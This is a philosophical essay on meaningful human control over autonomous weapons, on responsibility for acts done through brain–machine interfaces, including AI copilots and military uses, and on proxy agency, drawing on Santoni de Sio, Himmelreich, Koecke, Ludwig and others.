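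Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the two conditions to a dispute about near-time decisions, which are human decisions to launch a particular attack, made shortly before it. Peter Asaro and others think that meaningful human control always requires such a decision. Roorda thinks it doesn't, provided that commanders followed a proper targeting procedure, such as NATO's, before they sent the weapon out. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that the person in control need not be close to the effect in space or time, but they doubt that procedures are enough. They cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who argues that a general sending out an autonomous drone would have to consider, among other things, its accuracy, its ability to comply with the law in that particular place, whether the enemy could take it over, and whether her staff could switch it off at once. A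 general who cannot assess all this does not meet the tracing condition, even if she follows the procedure. They also thought that the robots of 2018 would probably fail the tracking condition in the confusion of a real battlefield. Their account therefore allows control by authorising in principle, but it would have ruled out many uses that militaries had in mind.

A system can meet both conditions and still be used to do wrong. On this account, a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack still has meaningful human control. She is culpable because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are bad, and she understands what it will do.

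### Gaining control by handing it over

If control depends on how well the outcome fits someone's reasons, a person might have more control after she lets go of the controls. In a 2021 passage that van de Poel and Sand quote, Di Nucci says that "in order to increase (or improve) control, we must cede it". He argues that software controls cars and many other things better than we do, so if we care about control, we should let software control them.

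This is persuasive as long as one keeps track of what is being controlled. Someone who lets software steer gives up control over the steering. If the software steers better than she does, she may gain control over whether she arrives safely, but only if the car still goes where she wants. A passenger gains no control from an excellent taxi driver who ignores her directions.

Someone who delegates therefore still has work to do. Van de Poel and Sand describe that work using Robert Goodin's account of what it takes to "see to it" that something happens. The person has to satisfy herself that some process will bring it about, check from time to time that the process is still working, and change or replace it if it isn't. She need not produce the result by her own action. A commander could meet the first requirement by testing a weapon thoroughly before launch, but to meet the other two she needs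 to stay in contact with it.

Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio explain in more detail how someone can have more control over a system while handling it less. When a car turns right, the driver's reason may be that she wants to leave the motorway, to go home, or to be well rested because she cares about doing well at work. They place such reasons on a "proximity scale" (Veluwenkamp 2022). Nearer reasons tend to be simpler and closer in time to the car's behaviour, and further ones more general. They also suggest that a car should act on a nearer reason only if it does not conflict with a further one. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, describes this rule with their example of Lucy, who wants to drive manually and takes over from her self-driving car. The car allows this until she fails to slow down for an obstruction, then takes back control because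 her wish to drive now conflicts with reasons of safety.

Mecacci and Santoni de Sio apply this to the 2016 crash in which a Tesla driving itself hit a lorry, killing the Tesla's driver. The car would have slowed if he had pressed the brake, so it responded to his immediate intentions. But he also intended to arrive alive, and the car failed to recognise the lorry or detect that he was not ready to take over. Better automation would have given him more control. The same may be true of weapons. An operator who fires a missile has excellent control over when it launches, but she fires it to hit a combatant, and whether she does depends largely on what she and her sensors can detect about the target.

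### Whose reasons must the system track?

Veluwenkamp objects that "reasons" is ambiguous here. A motivating reason is the reason for which someone acts, which he takes to be a belief together with a desire. A normative reason is a fact that counts in favour of acting. If I take an umbrella to work because I wrongly believe it will rain, I have a motivating reason but no normative one. He notes that Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, like others who apply the account, write mostly about intentions and plans. But the account gets much of its plausibility from Fischer and Ravizza, and he argues that they must mean normative reasons. A drug addict has very strong motivating reasons to take the drug, but she lacks control because she cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it.

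If tracking is about normative reasons, it may be unable to tell us who is in control. Veluwenkamp's argument goes as follows:

1. An account of meaningful human control should tell us who is responsible when a system does harm.
2. Its defenders give tracking an important part in this, since they hold that the people whose reasons the system tracks are in control of it.
3. On some moral theories, such as classical utilitarianism, all normative reasons are the same for everyone. If so, no set of reasons belongs to one person and not to another, and tracking cannot pick anyone out.

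Suppose a truck is carrying wounded people. On such a theory, this fact gives the operator, the designer and the defence minister a reason not to bomb it. A weapon that responds to this fact therefore tracks the reasons of all three.

He sees three possible responses. Defenders could deny that all reasons are shared, but on many moral theories they are. They could go back to motivating reasons, which do belong to particular people, but then they would lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza's theory. Or, as he prefers, they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, and tracking only to determine whether the system responds to the right reasons.

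It is probably the best of the three if he is right about normative reasons, but that reading has a problem he does not discuss. When the commander knowingly launches an unlawful attack, the weapon does what she wants and does not respond to the normative reasons against it. On his reading, the weapon fails the tracking condition, so it is not under meaningful human control. That is hard to believe, and Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say the opposite. Kozlovski raises a related problem with a gambling addict who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will gamble away his child's college fund. The normative reasons are all against it, but it isn't obvious that the car should refuse. Perhaps motivating reasons matter for who is in control, and normative reasons for whether anyone should use the system.

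If tracing alone settles who is responsible, as Veluwenkamp prefers, the test is what a person understands about the weapon and her own position. Someone who only authorises an attack by sending a weapon out can pass that test, just as someone who fires one can.

### When the reasons do not settle what to do

Kozlovski worries instead that there may be no best option for the system to find. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and a clarinettist. Neither need be better, but it would be strange to call them exactly equal, because then she could reasonably toss a coin. Kozlovski thinks such cases are common. In one of his examples, a commander whose soldiers have mutinied over unpaid wages can either negotiate or punish them harshly. More information or computing power would not reveal a single right response. A designer could give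 every reason a numerical weight and let a machine calculate the answer, but the numbers would measure something that has no real unit.

This is also a problem for tracing. If a system recommends giving an organ to patient A rather than patient B, the doctor may have to explain why. Citing A's age is not enough, because other facts favour B and the reasons as a whole do not settle which patient should get the organ.

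Kozlovski mentions several possible answers but leaves developing them to later work. Designers could make the standard of comparison more precise, although their choice would be arbitrary. The system could decline to recommend an option, which would make it much less useful if such cases are common. Or a person could commit to one option, which on Ruth Chang's view gives her a new reason to choose it.

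A defender of tracking could reply that the system only has to avoid options that the reasons rule out. If several options remain, it responds to reasons whichever it picks. That seems fine for choosing a route home, but less satisfying for choosing between two lives, because someone will want to know why this person died. If Chang is right, there is a good argument for leaving such choices to a human. But a human who picks an option and tells a machine to carry it out has committed herself just as much as if she had carried it out herself.

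### Does the outcome depend on the order?

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, offers an account that says nothing about how the weapon weighs reasons. He wants to show that commanders have enough control to prevent a responsibility gap, at least as far as control is concerned. He calls it robust tracking control. A person has control over whether an outcome *x* occurs if:

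1. there is an order she can give, such that
2. if she were to give it, *x* would occur in all relevantly similar situations, and
3. if she were not to give it, *x* would not occur in any relevantly similar situation.

He says that a closely equivalent version in terms of probabilities is possible. The natural one is:

P(*x* | order) = 1 and P(*x* | no order) = 0

Raising the probability of an outcome is therefore not enough to control it. The only bodily act the definition mentions is giving an order, which Himmelreich interprets broadly enough to include describing a mission in a form the machine can process. He models the definition on regulative control, making it stricter than guidance control, because he wants to show that commanders have control even by a standard that favours his opponents.

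In his simplest case, a commander orders a reliable autonomous weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time, and it does. The weapon would bomb the compound if she gave the order and not otherwise, so she controls whether this happens. He assumes that no second commander could give the same order, which avoids the problem of the poisoned lake. A harder case is one where she orders the weapon to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets, and then loses contact with it.

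Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 100 relevantly similar missions. If the commander gives the order, the weapon carries out one strike in each mission. Of these strikes, 97 are lawful and 3 hit surrendering soldiers. Without the order, there are no strikes.

| Outcome | With the order | Without the order | Do the conditions hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lawful strike | 97 of 100 | 0 of 100 | No |
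| A strike on surrendering soldiers | 3 of 100 | 0 of 100 | No |
| A strike of one kind or the other | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Yes |
| A 3 per cent risk of striking surrendering soldiers | 100 of 100 | 0 of 100 | Yes |

Suppose her mission turns out to be one of the three. She lacks robust tracking control over the strike on these soldiers, because in 97 similar missions the same order leads to something else. She doesn't control whether a lawful strike occurs either, because the definition requires her order to lead to one in all 100 missions, and it does so in only 97. But she does control whether there is a 3 per cent risk of a strike like the one on these soldiers, since the risk is there whenever she gives the order and never when she doesn't.

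The fourth row differs a little from Himmelreich's account. He says the commander controls the outcome that some target or none is bombed, and adds in a footnote that the weapon is deployed in either case. That outcome amounts to little more than her sending the weapon out, and it would be the same if 60 missions in 100 went wrong. If the risk itself is the outcome, its size matters too, and she can control its size provided that another order, such as one for a smaller area, would have made it smaller.

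Two features of the definition make it less certain that the commander lacks control over the particular strike. Himmelreich offers it only as a sufficient condition, so someone who does not meet it might still have another kind of control. He also leaves open which situations count as relevantly similar. If they had to match the actual one in every detail, including the light and the sensor noise, the weapon might well strike the same soldiers every time, and she would then control that strike. It is more natural to count situations as similar if she could not have told them apart when she gave the order, and on that standard the table is correct.

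This kind of control can also conflict with tracking in Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's sense. For example, a weapon that holds its fire when children appear responds better to reasons than one that always fires when ordered, but it gives the commander less robust control over whether the strike takes place. She can get that control back by ordering a strike on condition that no children are there.

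### Is control over a risk enough to answer for a death?

If the commander controls only the risk, it may seem that nobody has to answer for the soldiers who died. Himmelreich presents the difficulty as three claims that cannot all be true:

1. The commander does not control whether these particular soldiers die.
2. Responsibility requires control.
3. The commander is responsible for their deaths.

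Fischer and Ravizza would reject the first, because guidance control is easier to have. Philosophers reject the second if they think we can be responsible for how things happen to turn out, or if they trace responsibility for an outcome back to an earlier choice. Himmelreich rejects the third. In his view the commander is responsible for taking the risk, which means at least that others can demand that she justify it. Whether they should also blame her depends on other things, such as the evidence she had.

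Himmelreich supports this with two cases. In one, a killer starts a machine that randomly kills one of two victims. The killer does not control which of them dies but is plainly responsible, and Himmelreich thinks this is partly because the killer controls whether one of them dies. In the other, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, and the climber and a ranger die. She meant well and may have done nothing wrong, but she has to answer for the decision.

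The commander is not much like the killer, because most of her missions end lawfully, while whatever his machine does is murder. She is more like the head of the rescue team, but everyone involved in the rescue knew it was dangerous, and the climber would have died without it. The surrendering soldiers did not stand to benefit from the mission in this way, so the commander probably has more to answer for than the head of the rescue team.

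Himmelreich's position also implies that luck makes no difference to responsibility. All 100 commanders in the invented example took the same risk, so the 97 whose missions went well have as much to answer for as the 3 whose missions did not. He could say that a death merely prompts people to ask about the risk. But when he discusses the rescue, he quotes the legal philosopher Antony Duff, who says we must answer for the harms we cause, even by accident. Duff's claim supports holding the commander responsible for the deaths themselves.

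It may therefore be better to reject the first claim. The commander could not have ensured that these soldiers died, but she could have prevented their deaths by withholding the order. She could also foresee that something like this might happen, as Himmelreich argues. The power to prevent a death seems to matter more to whether she must answer for it than the power to guarantee it. Performing the act would not give her more control of the kind Himmelreich defines. If she had flown the missions and fired the missiles herself, and had also mistaken surrendering soldiers for fighters 3 times in 100, the numbers in the table would be the same.

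## Acting through a brain–machine interface

Users of real brain–machine interfaces have less control over their devices than Jim has over his ball-shooting machine, and some interfaces respond to brain activity that the user never chose to produce. So even if Jim's case shows that a person can act without moving, it doesn't follow that everything an interface does is an act of its user.

### From a thought to a moving arm

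Suppose a woman has a robotic arm that she moves by imagining movements. Five steps lead from her to the moving arm, and each can go wrong in its own way:

1. **The mental act or response.** She imagines closing her right hand, which activates a different part of the brain from imagining a movement of her foot. She may also imagine it without meaning to, as people do when their minds wander.
2. **The recorded signal.** Electrodes on her scalp, on the surface of her brain or inside it pick up the activity. Scalp electrodes need no surgery, but the skull weakens the signal.
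3. **The decoder.** Software filters the signal and classifies it as one command or another. It can mistake one pattern for another, and it needs regular recalibration.
4. **The command.** Some systems pass on a goal, such as "get the cup", and leave the path to the machine. Others need a string of small instructions ("right, right, right"), which gives her more say over the movement but takes a lot of concentration.
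5. **The device.** The arm may jam, or hit someone who has just stepped in the way.

*When Thinking is Doing* (Rainey, Maslen and Savulescu, 2020) compares two men who each punch someone during an argument and then say they didn't mean to. Sam used his own arm, and hardly anyone would believe him. Bob used a robotic arm that he moves by vividly imagining movements, and he may be telling the truth. He might have pictured the punch involuntarily, or the decoder might have classified a hazy intention as a command.

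Rainey and colleagues think there will always be a limit on how much control such a device can give, because nobody knows what in the brain separates having a plan from starting to carry it out. For example, someone can intend to make coffee the whole time she is reading a paper, before she gets up and makes it. Their conclusion doesn't quite follow, since a decoder trained on enough examples might detect a difference that scientists can't yet describe. But *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum* offers some support for their view, citing findings that the best-known electrical sign of an approaching movement looks the same when people only imagine moving.

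The "conundrum" in that paper's title concerns Noland Arbaugh, the Neuralink patient who plays chess by thought. Suppose he considers moving a pawn to d3 and then, a fraction of a second later, to d4. The two thoughts activate overlapping areas of the brain, so the interface might play a move he was only thinking about. Engineers could make the decoder respond only to the strongest signals, but people's mental images vary greatly in vividness, and no study has shown that a stronger signal means a firmer intention.

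The paper calls the resulting move voluntary but unintentional. "Voluntary" seems the wrong word, because Arbaugh's voluntary act was thinking about the move. He is more like the person in Davidson's example who unintentionally alerts a burglar by switching on the light. He may well be the agent who moved the pawn, but he didn't control whether it moved.

### Wanting a letter and noticing a target

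Researchers usually divide interfaces into active, reactive and passive ones. With an active interface, the user performs a mental task to give a command, as Bob does. A reactive interface presents a stimulus and reads the brain's response to it. In the best-known example, letters flash on a screen one after another while the user concentrates on the one she wants, and her brain produces a characteristic signal about 300 milliseconds after that letter flashes. A passive interface only monitors the user, for instance for lapses of attention at work.

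The word "reactive" covers two very different situations. A person spelling through a reactive interface can't produce the signal at will, but she chooses to attend to the letter she wants. Steinert, Bublitz and colleagues (2018), in *Doing Things with Thoughts*, find the label misleading because such a user is quite active. Koecke (2025), in *Merging man and machine*, a legal assessment of interfaces in war, uses "reactive" for a system that reads the brain's response to a target before the person is aware of having seen it.

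The electrical signal may be much the same in both cases. But the person who is spelling has already decided what she wants when the signal occurs, whereas the soldier's signal shows only that her brain has registered something, and people often notice things without deciding to act on them.

### Which of these events are acts

Steinert and colleagues start from the standard causal theory of action, on which an event is an act if an intention causes it in the right way. Moving a cursor by imagining a hand movement and picking a letter by attending to it both count as acts on this theory. Events that a passive interface brings about do not count. If a computer game becomes easier because the interface detected the player's frustration, she hasn't made it easier, even though the change began in her brain.

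They also hold that everything a person does through an interface is "non-basic", meaning that she does it by doing something else, in this case the mental task. This claim is plausible for beginners. Rainey and colleagues, who accept it, compare catching a ball with a robotic arm to catching it with a net, because the user has to concentrate more on the device than on the ball. The claim is less plausible for practised users. Arbaugh says that he just stares somewhere on the screen and the cursor goes where he wants it to. He may now move the cursor as directly as people raise an arm, without doing something else in order to move it.

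Steinert and colleagues then add a requirement of control, and distinguish three kinds:

- **Executory control** is the power to start the movement by a command.
- **Guidance control** is the power to adjust the movement while it happens. This is closer to Frankfurt's idea of guidance than to Fischer and Ravizza's.
- **Veto control** is the power to stop it.

They suggest that an event can be a person's act if she starts or guides it, but that the power to veto it is not enough on its own. This affects the interfaces engineers are now trying to build, which would predict what the user wants and start the movement without a command. Such devices might suit patients best, because giving commands is tiring. But the patient would no longer start the movement, and often she could not guide it either.

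The rule seems too strict in general. Steinert and colleagues apply it to the hand movements people make in conversation, which nobody consciously starts or guides, and conclude that these are not acts. Most of us would say that someone who waves her hands while telling a story is doing something. The rule is also hard to reconcile with Frankfurt's view that the coasting driver is guiding his car. Still, the storyteller's gestures come from her own effort to tell the story, while the predictive device moves because software has estimated what its user would like. One can therefore reject the general rule and still agree with them about predictive interfaces.

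### The law's "willed bodily movement"

Criminal law contains a version of the Embodiment View. The US Model Penal Code defines an act as "a bodily movement", and German legal scholars have settled on a similar definition, a bodily movement that the will controls. Steinert and colleagues point out that, if courts applied this literally, a person who deliberately injured someone through a brain–machine interface would have committed no act. A court might stretch the definition to cover a prosthetic arm by treating the arm as part of the body, but it could hardly do the same for a drone in another country. A pilot who flies the drone with a joystick meets the definition because she moves her fingers.

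Rainey and colleagues find this result absurd and want lawmakers to broaden the definition. They think the law should mostly treat acts through an interface like any others, perhaps as complicated tool use, but make an allowance for people who depend on the interface. Suppose Nina depends on a thought-controlled wheelchair, while Rick uses one for fun. If each accidentally runs into a bystander, Rick is more to blame, because he had no need to take the risk. A soldier who could have used a joystick is more like Rick than Nina, although if her superiors ordered her to use the interface, much of the blame would be theirs.

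Steinert and colleagues take seriously the risk that broadening the definition would make some thoughts offences. They consider a definition that includes any mental act that produces an effect in the external world. Suppose one person has sexual thoughts about another, who knows about this and is distressed by it. Under this definition, the thinking might be an offence, although the law has long left people's thoughts alone. A narrower definition would avoid this, for example by covering only mental acts by which a person operates a device she knows she is connected to. She would still have to watch her thoughts, but only while connected.

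The difference between performing and authorising an act already matters a great deal in assisted dying. When patients take a lethal drug themselves, their physical control over taking it is a safeguard, but a patient who cannot move at all has no such control. *Brain–Computer Interfaces, Completely Locked-In State in Neurodegenerative Diseases, and End-of-Life Decisions* suggests that control by brain signals could plausibly be accepted instead. It argues that if users are liable for harm they do to others through an interface, they should also be able to take responsibility for what they do to themselves.

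This is a reasonable argument that the patient would be performing the act. But the safeguard presumably also exists to show that she meant it, and a decoder's output is weaker evidence of that than lifting a glass by hand, because the decoder sometimes classifies a passing thought as a command.

### Two problems of moral luck

In *Two Problems of Moral Luck for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Miller asks what follows when an interface misreads its user. Terry and Barry each stand on top of a skyscraper with a business rival and plan to push him off on some later occasion. Within moments, Terry's conscience troubles him and he gives up the plan. Barry would have done the same, but the interface controlling his prosthetic arms mistakes the plan for a command to act now, and the arms push the rival to his death.

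This raises a problem about blame, because bringing about a death seems worse than briefly planning one, yet the only difference between the two men is a malfunction that Barry did not control. It also raises a problem about punishment. Miller describes Jerry, who drives to work in a car with faulty steering because he can't afford the repair, and kills a pedestrian when the car veers. Jerry plausibly deserves punishment for involuntary manslaughter. Barry also knew that his device sometimes malfunctions, so he seems to deserve punishment too, while Terry deserves none.

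Miller argues that Barry deserves neither blame nor punishment for the death, though he may deserve blame for the plan. A person is to blame for an outcome only if it was reasonable to expect her to foresee it. Barry could have foreseen the death only by constantly checking his plans, even fleeting ones, for ways the interface might misread them. It would be unfair to ask that of people who depend on their devices all day.

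One could reply that Barry need only watch for murderous plans. Miller answers that the same thing could happen with a plan to submit a false tax return or break the speed limit, so the list of plans to watch for would become too long. This is not entirely convincing, because we can ask for more care where the possible harm is worse, and most people have so few murderous plans that noticing them would be no great burden.

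The solution gives soldiers much less protection than it gives patients. Miller accepts that it may be reasonable to expect extraordinary caution from able-bodied people who use an interface temporarily for recreation. A soldier who connects herself to a gun for a few hours isn't doing it for recreation, but she doesn't have to live with the device all day either. Her job also involves thinking about attacks she has not yet decided to make. She and whoever issued the weapon can therefore easily foresee a misreading like Barry's.

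### Whether it feels like one's own act

Psychologists often measure the sense of agency, the feeling that one is causing something, by asking people to rate it. They also use a timing effect called intentional binding, which is explained in *Measuring embodiment*, a 2022 review of methods. People perceive the effects of their own voluntary acts as coming sooner than effects caused by someone or something else, so a shorter perceived delay suggests a stronger sense of agency.

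On the whole, people feel more agency when an interface works well. Caspar, De Beir and colleagues (2021), in *How using brain-machine interfaces influences the human sense of agency*, had participants move a robotic hand by imagining movements, which a computer decoded from scalp electrodes. Across two studies, participants felt less agency when they had less control over the hand. The lack of bodily feedback did not seem to affect their sense of agency.

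But people can also feel agency over things they did not control. In *Visual Feedback Dominates the Sense of Agency for Brain-Machine Actions*, Evans, Gale and colleagues (2015) showed participants movements that differed from what the interface had decoded. This normally weakened the sense of agency, but that sense could stay high when the change corrected a movement the participant was controlling badly. People seem to judge their agency largely by whether they see the movement they wanted.

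Experiments with fake feedback point the same way. *Mine Works Better* (2021) reports several of them:

- In one, people felt agency although they had no actual control over what the device did.
- In another, 80 per cent of attempts appeared to succeed whatever the participants' brains were doing, and the apparent success could come up to three seconds late.
- In a third, participants moved a robot that genuinely responded 80 per cent of the time and rated their agency at 3.1 out of 7. When the experimenters added fake successes to bring the rate up to 90 per cent, the rating rose to 4.6.

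Most of this work uses scalp electrodes and healthy volunteers. Serino and colleagues (2022) instead studied a tetraplegic man with an implant in his motor cortex. The system decodes his commands and electrically stimulates his muscles to move his paralysed hand. He rated his sense of agency over movements made on cue, and activity in his motor cortex after each movement varied both with his rating and with whether the feedback matched the command. *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity* (2025) combines data from this man, including a second experiment on how he perceived the timing of movements he started himself, with scalp recordings from healthy volunteers. It links the sense of agency to brain rhythms that occur before the movement, when the person has no feedback to judge by.

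Only one person in these experiments had an implant, so the results may not hold for others. His case is still philosophically interesting because his biological body moves. He meets all three conditions of the Embodiment View, while someone who sends the same command to a robotic hand fails one of them. It is hard to believe that only one of these two people is acting.

Users' accounts fit the experiments. In the interview study *What is it like to use a BCI?* (2020), users felt they were the agent when the device produced what they had in mind. One said, "I can make a machine do it." An editorial, *Understanding Technology, Changing the World*, describes a German survey by Schmid and colleagues in which respondents strongly supported holding users responsible for what they do through an interface. Users themselves apparently tend to deny responsibility when the device fails or does harm.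 They may be right in some cases, since the decoder often causes the failures. But because their sense of agency depends so much on success, it is poor evidence of who controlled what.

### How much help turns performing into authorising

Decoders increasingly come with artificial intelligence that helps users reach their goals. In *Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots*, Johannes Lee, Jonathan Kao and colleagues (2025) tested such copilots using brain signals recorded by scalp electrodes. With a copilot, a paralysed participant hit 3.9 times as many targets with a cursor. He could also use a robotic arm to move blocks to set places, which he could not do without the copilot. The participant and the machine clearly both contributed, which raises the question of how large the machine's share can become before he is only telling it what to do.

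In a simple model of shared control, the cursor's movement *v* is a weighted average of the movement *u* decoded from the user's brain and the movement *m* that the machine computes:

*v* = (1 − *a*)*u* + *a m*

Here *a* is the machine's share. Whether *a* is below one half is a poor test of whether the user performs the act. If the machine works out from her signals which target she is aiming at and always moves the cursor there, she determines where it goes even when *a* is 0.9. Similarly, a driver steers a car with power steering even though a motor does much of the work of turning the wheels. On the other hand, a machine that contributed almost nothing to aiming a gun but decided when to fire would have taken over the most important part of the act.

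It is more useful to ask which questions the user's signals settle, and whether the result would have been different if she had changed her mind. The same interface can then give her quite different roles:

| What her signals do | Example | Her role |
|---|---|---|
| Direct the movement throughout | She steers a wheelchair turn by turn | She performs the act |
| Set a goal, and the machine finds the way | "Get the cup" | Disputed |
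| Accept or reject what the machine proposes | She confirms a target that software has picked out | She authorises |
| Stop a movement that the machine has started | A predictive arm reaches for a glass, and she can halt it | She supervises |
| Set off the device before she is aware of anything | A gun fires when her brain registers a target | None of these at that moment |

Philosophers will disagree about the second row. Rainey and colleagues suggest that a "smart" device's action may be like a task its user has given to an employee, in which case she authorises the action. Himmelreich allows that a pilot who has programmed a drone's patrol may perform the patrol herself. The answer may depend on how much the goal leaves the machine to decide. The arm can fetch a particular cup in only a few ways, and the user probably doesn't care which one it uses. But if she tells a machine to "deal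 with the truck", it has to make choices that she would care about very much.

A user can move down the table without losing control. *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech* (Maslen and Rainey, 2020) discusses devices that would turn imagined speech into sound for people who cannot speak. A very sensitive device might say aloud things that the user only meant to think. Rainey and colleagues suggest letting her hear each sentence before the device says it, so that she can stop it. This would be slow, and she would be approving sentences instead of simply speaking, but she would have more control over what other people hear.

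She may also not notice when her role changes. In the experiment by Evans and colleagues, participants could feel that a movement was theirs even when a machine had corrected it, and a good copilot makes such corrections all the time.

### Weapons that respond to the brain

Armed forces have been interested in these interfaces for years. The US defence research agency DARPA has funded work on them, and Koecke mentions a US patent, held by DARPA and Duke University, that lists weapons among the things brain signals might control. A 2019 US Army report predicted neural implants for controlling drones by 2050 or sooner. The two 2025 articles discussed here treat such weapons as a future technology. Koecke warns that they may never be developed, and that military research is secret, so published work may lag behind what exists.

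In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark considers a fighter pilot who supervises up to five armed drones flying alongside her. Artificial intelligence runs the drones, and she may be too slow to catch its mistakes. A brain–machine interface might let her stop an attack on a wrongly identified civilian aircraft in time, because the brain reacts faster than the hands. A 2020 RAND study that Enemark cites suggests that such interfaces could become the only way for humans to keep up.

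Enemark nevertheless opposes what he calls "cyborg-drone warfare", for two reasons. First, a captured pilot with an implant might still be able to summon her drones, so the enemy might kill her or force surgery on her when she should have the protection of a prisoner of war. Second, she might lose her agency, because the interface would also send information from the drones straight into her brain. She might come to feel "at one" with the artificial intelligence, and then the idea of overriding it would stop making sense to her, leaving her with no independent influence on the weapons.

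Nobody has tested this on pilots. Experiments on the sense of agency give it a little support, since people accept a machine's corrections as their own. But feeling at one with a machine does not always stop people from correcting it. Experienced drivers often feel at one with their cars and still brake. The danger is greater when the machine also supplies the information that would show it to be wrong, as it does for a pilot who sees the battle only through the drones' data. An ordinary screen can put her in the same position, which is a reason to give her independent information whatever interface she uses.

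Koecke asks whether a soldier could lawfully fire a machine gun through an interface. The gun is mounted on an unmanned vehicle, and there are two versions:

- **Mode A.** The soldier looks around through the vehicle's camera, decides on a target and imagines pressing a button with his right hand. The gun fires.
- **Mode B.** The soldier sees a rapid series of images of the surroundings, each lasting between 200 and 500 milliseconds. When his brain responds to a lawful target, the gun fires before he is aware of having seen it.

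Article 36 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to review new weapons. Koecke concludes that Mode A would pass this review, because the soldier can hesitate and look again like any other soldier, but that Mode B would fail. If a man without a uniform fires a rifle near some troops, he might be a fighter, or a farmer who has just shot a wolf. In Mode B, the gun may fire at him before the soldier has time to wonder which he is.

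The army could test how often a soldier's unconscious responses agree with what he decides when he looks at the same images carefully. In a 2017 study that Koecke cites, participants had to respond to people with guns and spare people without them, and the median error rate was between 5 and 12 per cent, depending on the set-up. But Koecke would object even to much better results, because attackers must take constant care to spare civilians, and letting the same soldier decide consciously is an obvious way to take more care.

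Koecke also rejects the argument that armies need the speed, partly because a ban would slow the enemy too, but this is true only if the enemy obeys the ban. Koecke acknowledges that some lawyers would apply the duty of care to particular attacks and not to the weapon itself.

Koecke's case against Mode B is ultimately that the soldier cannot veto a shot. Nobody can veto a shot after pulling a trigger either, but someone who pulls a trigger has normally decided to fire, while the soldier in Mode B has neither decided to fire nor had a chance to cancel. Designers could give him that chance by building in a short delay, but he would then be supervising the gun, and it would lose the speed it was built for.

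Mode A is strong evidence against requiring bodily movement, since the soldier chooses the target and fires, and pressing a real button would add nothing to his control. Mode B shows that a signal from a person's brain can fire a weapon without being that person's act or authorisation. By connecting himself to the gun earlier, the soldier did authorise it to fire at whatever his brain would respond to. This puts him in much the same position as a commander who sends out a weapon that selects its own targets. On Himmelreich's account, he would have to answer for taking that risk. A rule that required only a signal from a human before each shot would permit Mode B.

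## Acting through someone or something authorised to act

A soldier whose gun fires at whatever his brain registers does not perform the later shots, and neither does a commander whose weapon picks its own targets. If the shots are still their acts, that must be because one party's act can count as another's. People rely on this whenever they sell a house through an estate agent or plead in court through a lawyer, and philosophers have worked out in some detail how it happens. Killing is a harder case than most of their examples, which involve words and signatures.

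### Authors and actors

Hobbes gave the classic account in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). The "actor" speaks or acts in another's name, and the "author" owns those words and deeds. Hobbes compares owning an action to owning goods. He calls the right to possess a thing dominion and the right to do an action authority, so an actor with authority uses a right that belongs to the author. An agreement the actor makes within his commission binds the author as firmly as if the author had made it in person.

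Hobbes applies this to wrongdoing too. If the author commands something against the law of nature, and the actor had earlier agreed to obey him, only the author breaks that law. That is hard to believe of a soldier who shoots prisoners because his officer told him to, and courts since Nuremberg have mostly rejected it.

Himmelreich quotes two later versions of the idea. Joel Feinberg wrote in 1970 that a proxy can be the mere "mouthpiece" of his principal, a tool in much the same sense as a typewriter or a telephone. In 1979 David Copp used "secondary actions" for acts that we properly attribute to one person on the basis of what another person did. Feinberg's comparison fits only a proxy who passes on a message word for word. A lawyer who argues a case as she thinks best is not much like a typewriter, and neither is a weapon that chooses its targets, so the comparison does little to show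 that such a weapon could be a proxy.

Feinberg also denied that guilt can pass from one party to the other. In *Collective Responsibility* (1987), Hannah Arendt quotes his remark that "there can be no such thing as vicarious guilt" and agrees with it. On this view, a person may be liable for what someone else did, but she is guilty only of what she took part in. If that is right, a commander's guilt for a strike has to come from her own part in it, which is giving the order.

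### How a spokesperson's words become an announcement

Copp's definition picks out a class of acts without explaining how anyone comes to have them. Kirk Ludwig supplied a mechanism in a 2014 article on proxies. Ludwig (2017), in *Proxy Agency*, gives a shorter statement of it, using the example of a spokesperson. It has five steps:

1. Some rules create the activity they govern. People would drive without traffic laws, but nobody could play chess without the rules of chess, because playing chess consists partly in following them on purpose.
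2. The rules of chess say how a rook moves, but not which object is the rook. The players have to settle on the same object, and it can serve as the rook only because they both accept it as one. Ludwig calls this kind of function a *status function*. Banknotes and borders have status functions too.
3. A *status role* is a status function that belongs to a person, who fulfils it by acting intentionally. Judges and senators have status roles, and so do spokespeople.
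4. A company authorises someone by giving her the role of spokesperson and a message to deliver. Her audience must know how spokespeople work and that she is one.
5. When she delivers the message in that role, her words acquire a status function of their own. Everyone involved accepts them as committing the company, so the company has announced something.

The company takes part by authorising the spokesperson. On this account, its members are agents of the announcement in two ways. Their authorisation helps to cause the spokesperson's speech, and it is also part of what makes that speech an announcement by the company.

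The mechanism allows for proxies who make their own decisions. Suppose an investor gives someone a power of attorney to manage her shares as he judges best. According to Ludwig, she buys and sells shares through him and intentionally handles her investments, but she does not intentionally buy the particular shares he picks. Similarly, a commander who tells a lieutenant to attack enemy vehicles in a valley intends him to attack such vehicles, but does not intend him to attack the particular truck he picks.

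Proxies can also appoint further proxies if their authorisation allows it. A legislature, acting for the citizens, can hand some decisions to committees. The citizens are then indirectly agents of what the committees bring about, but the verb that describes a proxy's act may not apply to them. For example, citizens do not vote on a bill when their legislators vote on it. An army contains long chains of this kind, from a government through its generals to the person at the screen.

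### Killing is not like announcing

In *Proxy Assertion*, Ludwig contrasts twenty-dollar bills with guns to explain what a status function is. A bill works only because people accept it as money, while a gun fires because of its physical construction. Filing for bankruptcy also depends on acceptance. A company has filed once its lawyers hand in the right papers, because the court and everyone else accept this as the company's filing. Ludwig isn't discussing war, but the contrast matters there because killing, like firing a gun, doesn't depend on what anyone accepts.

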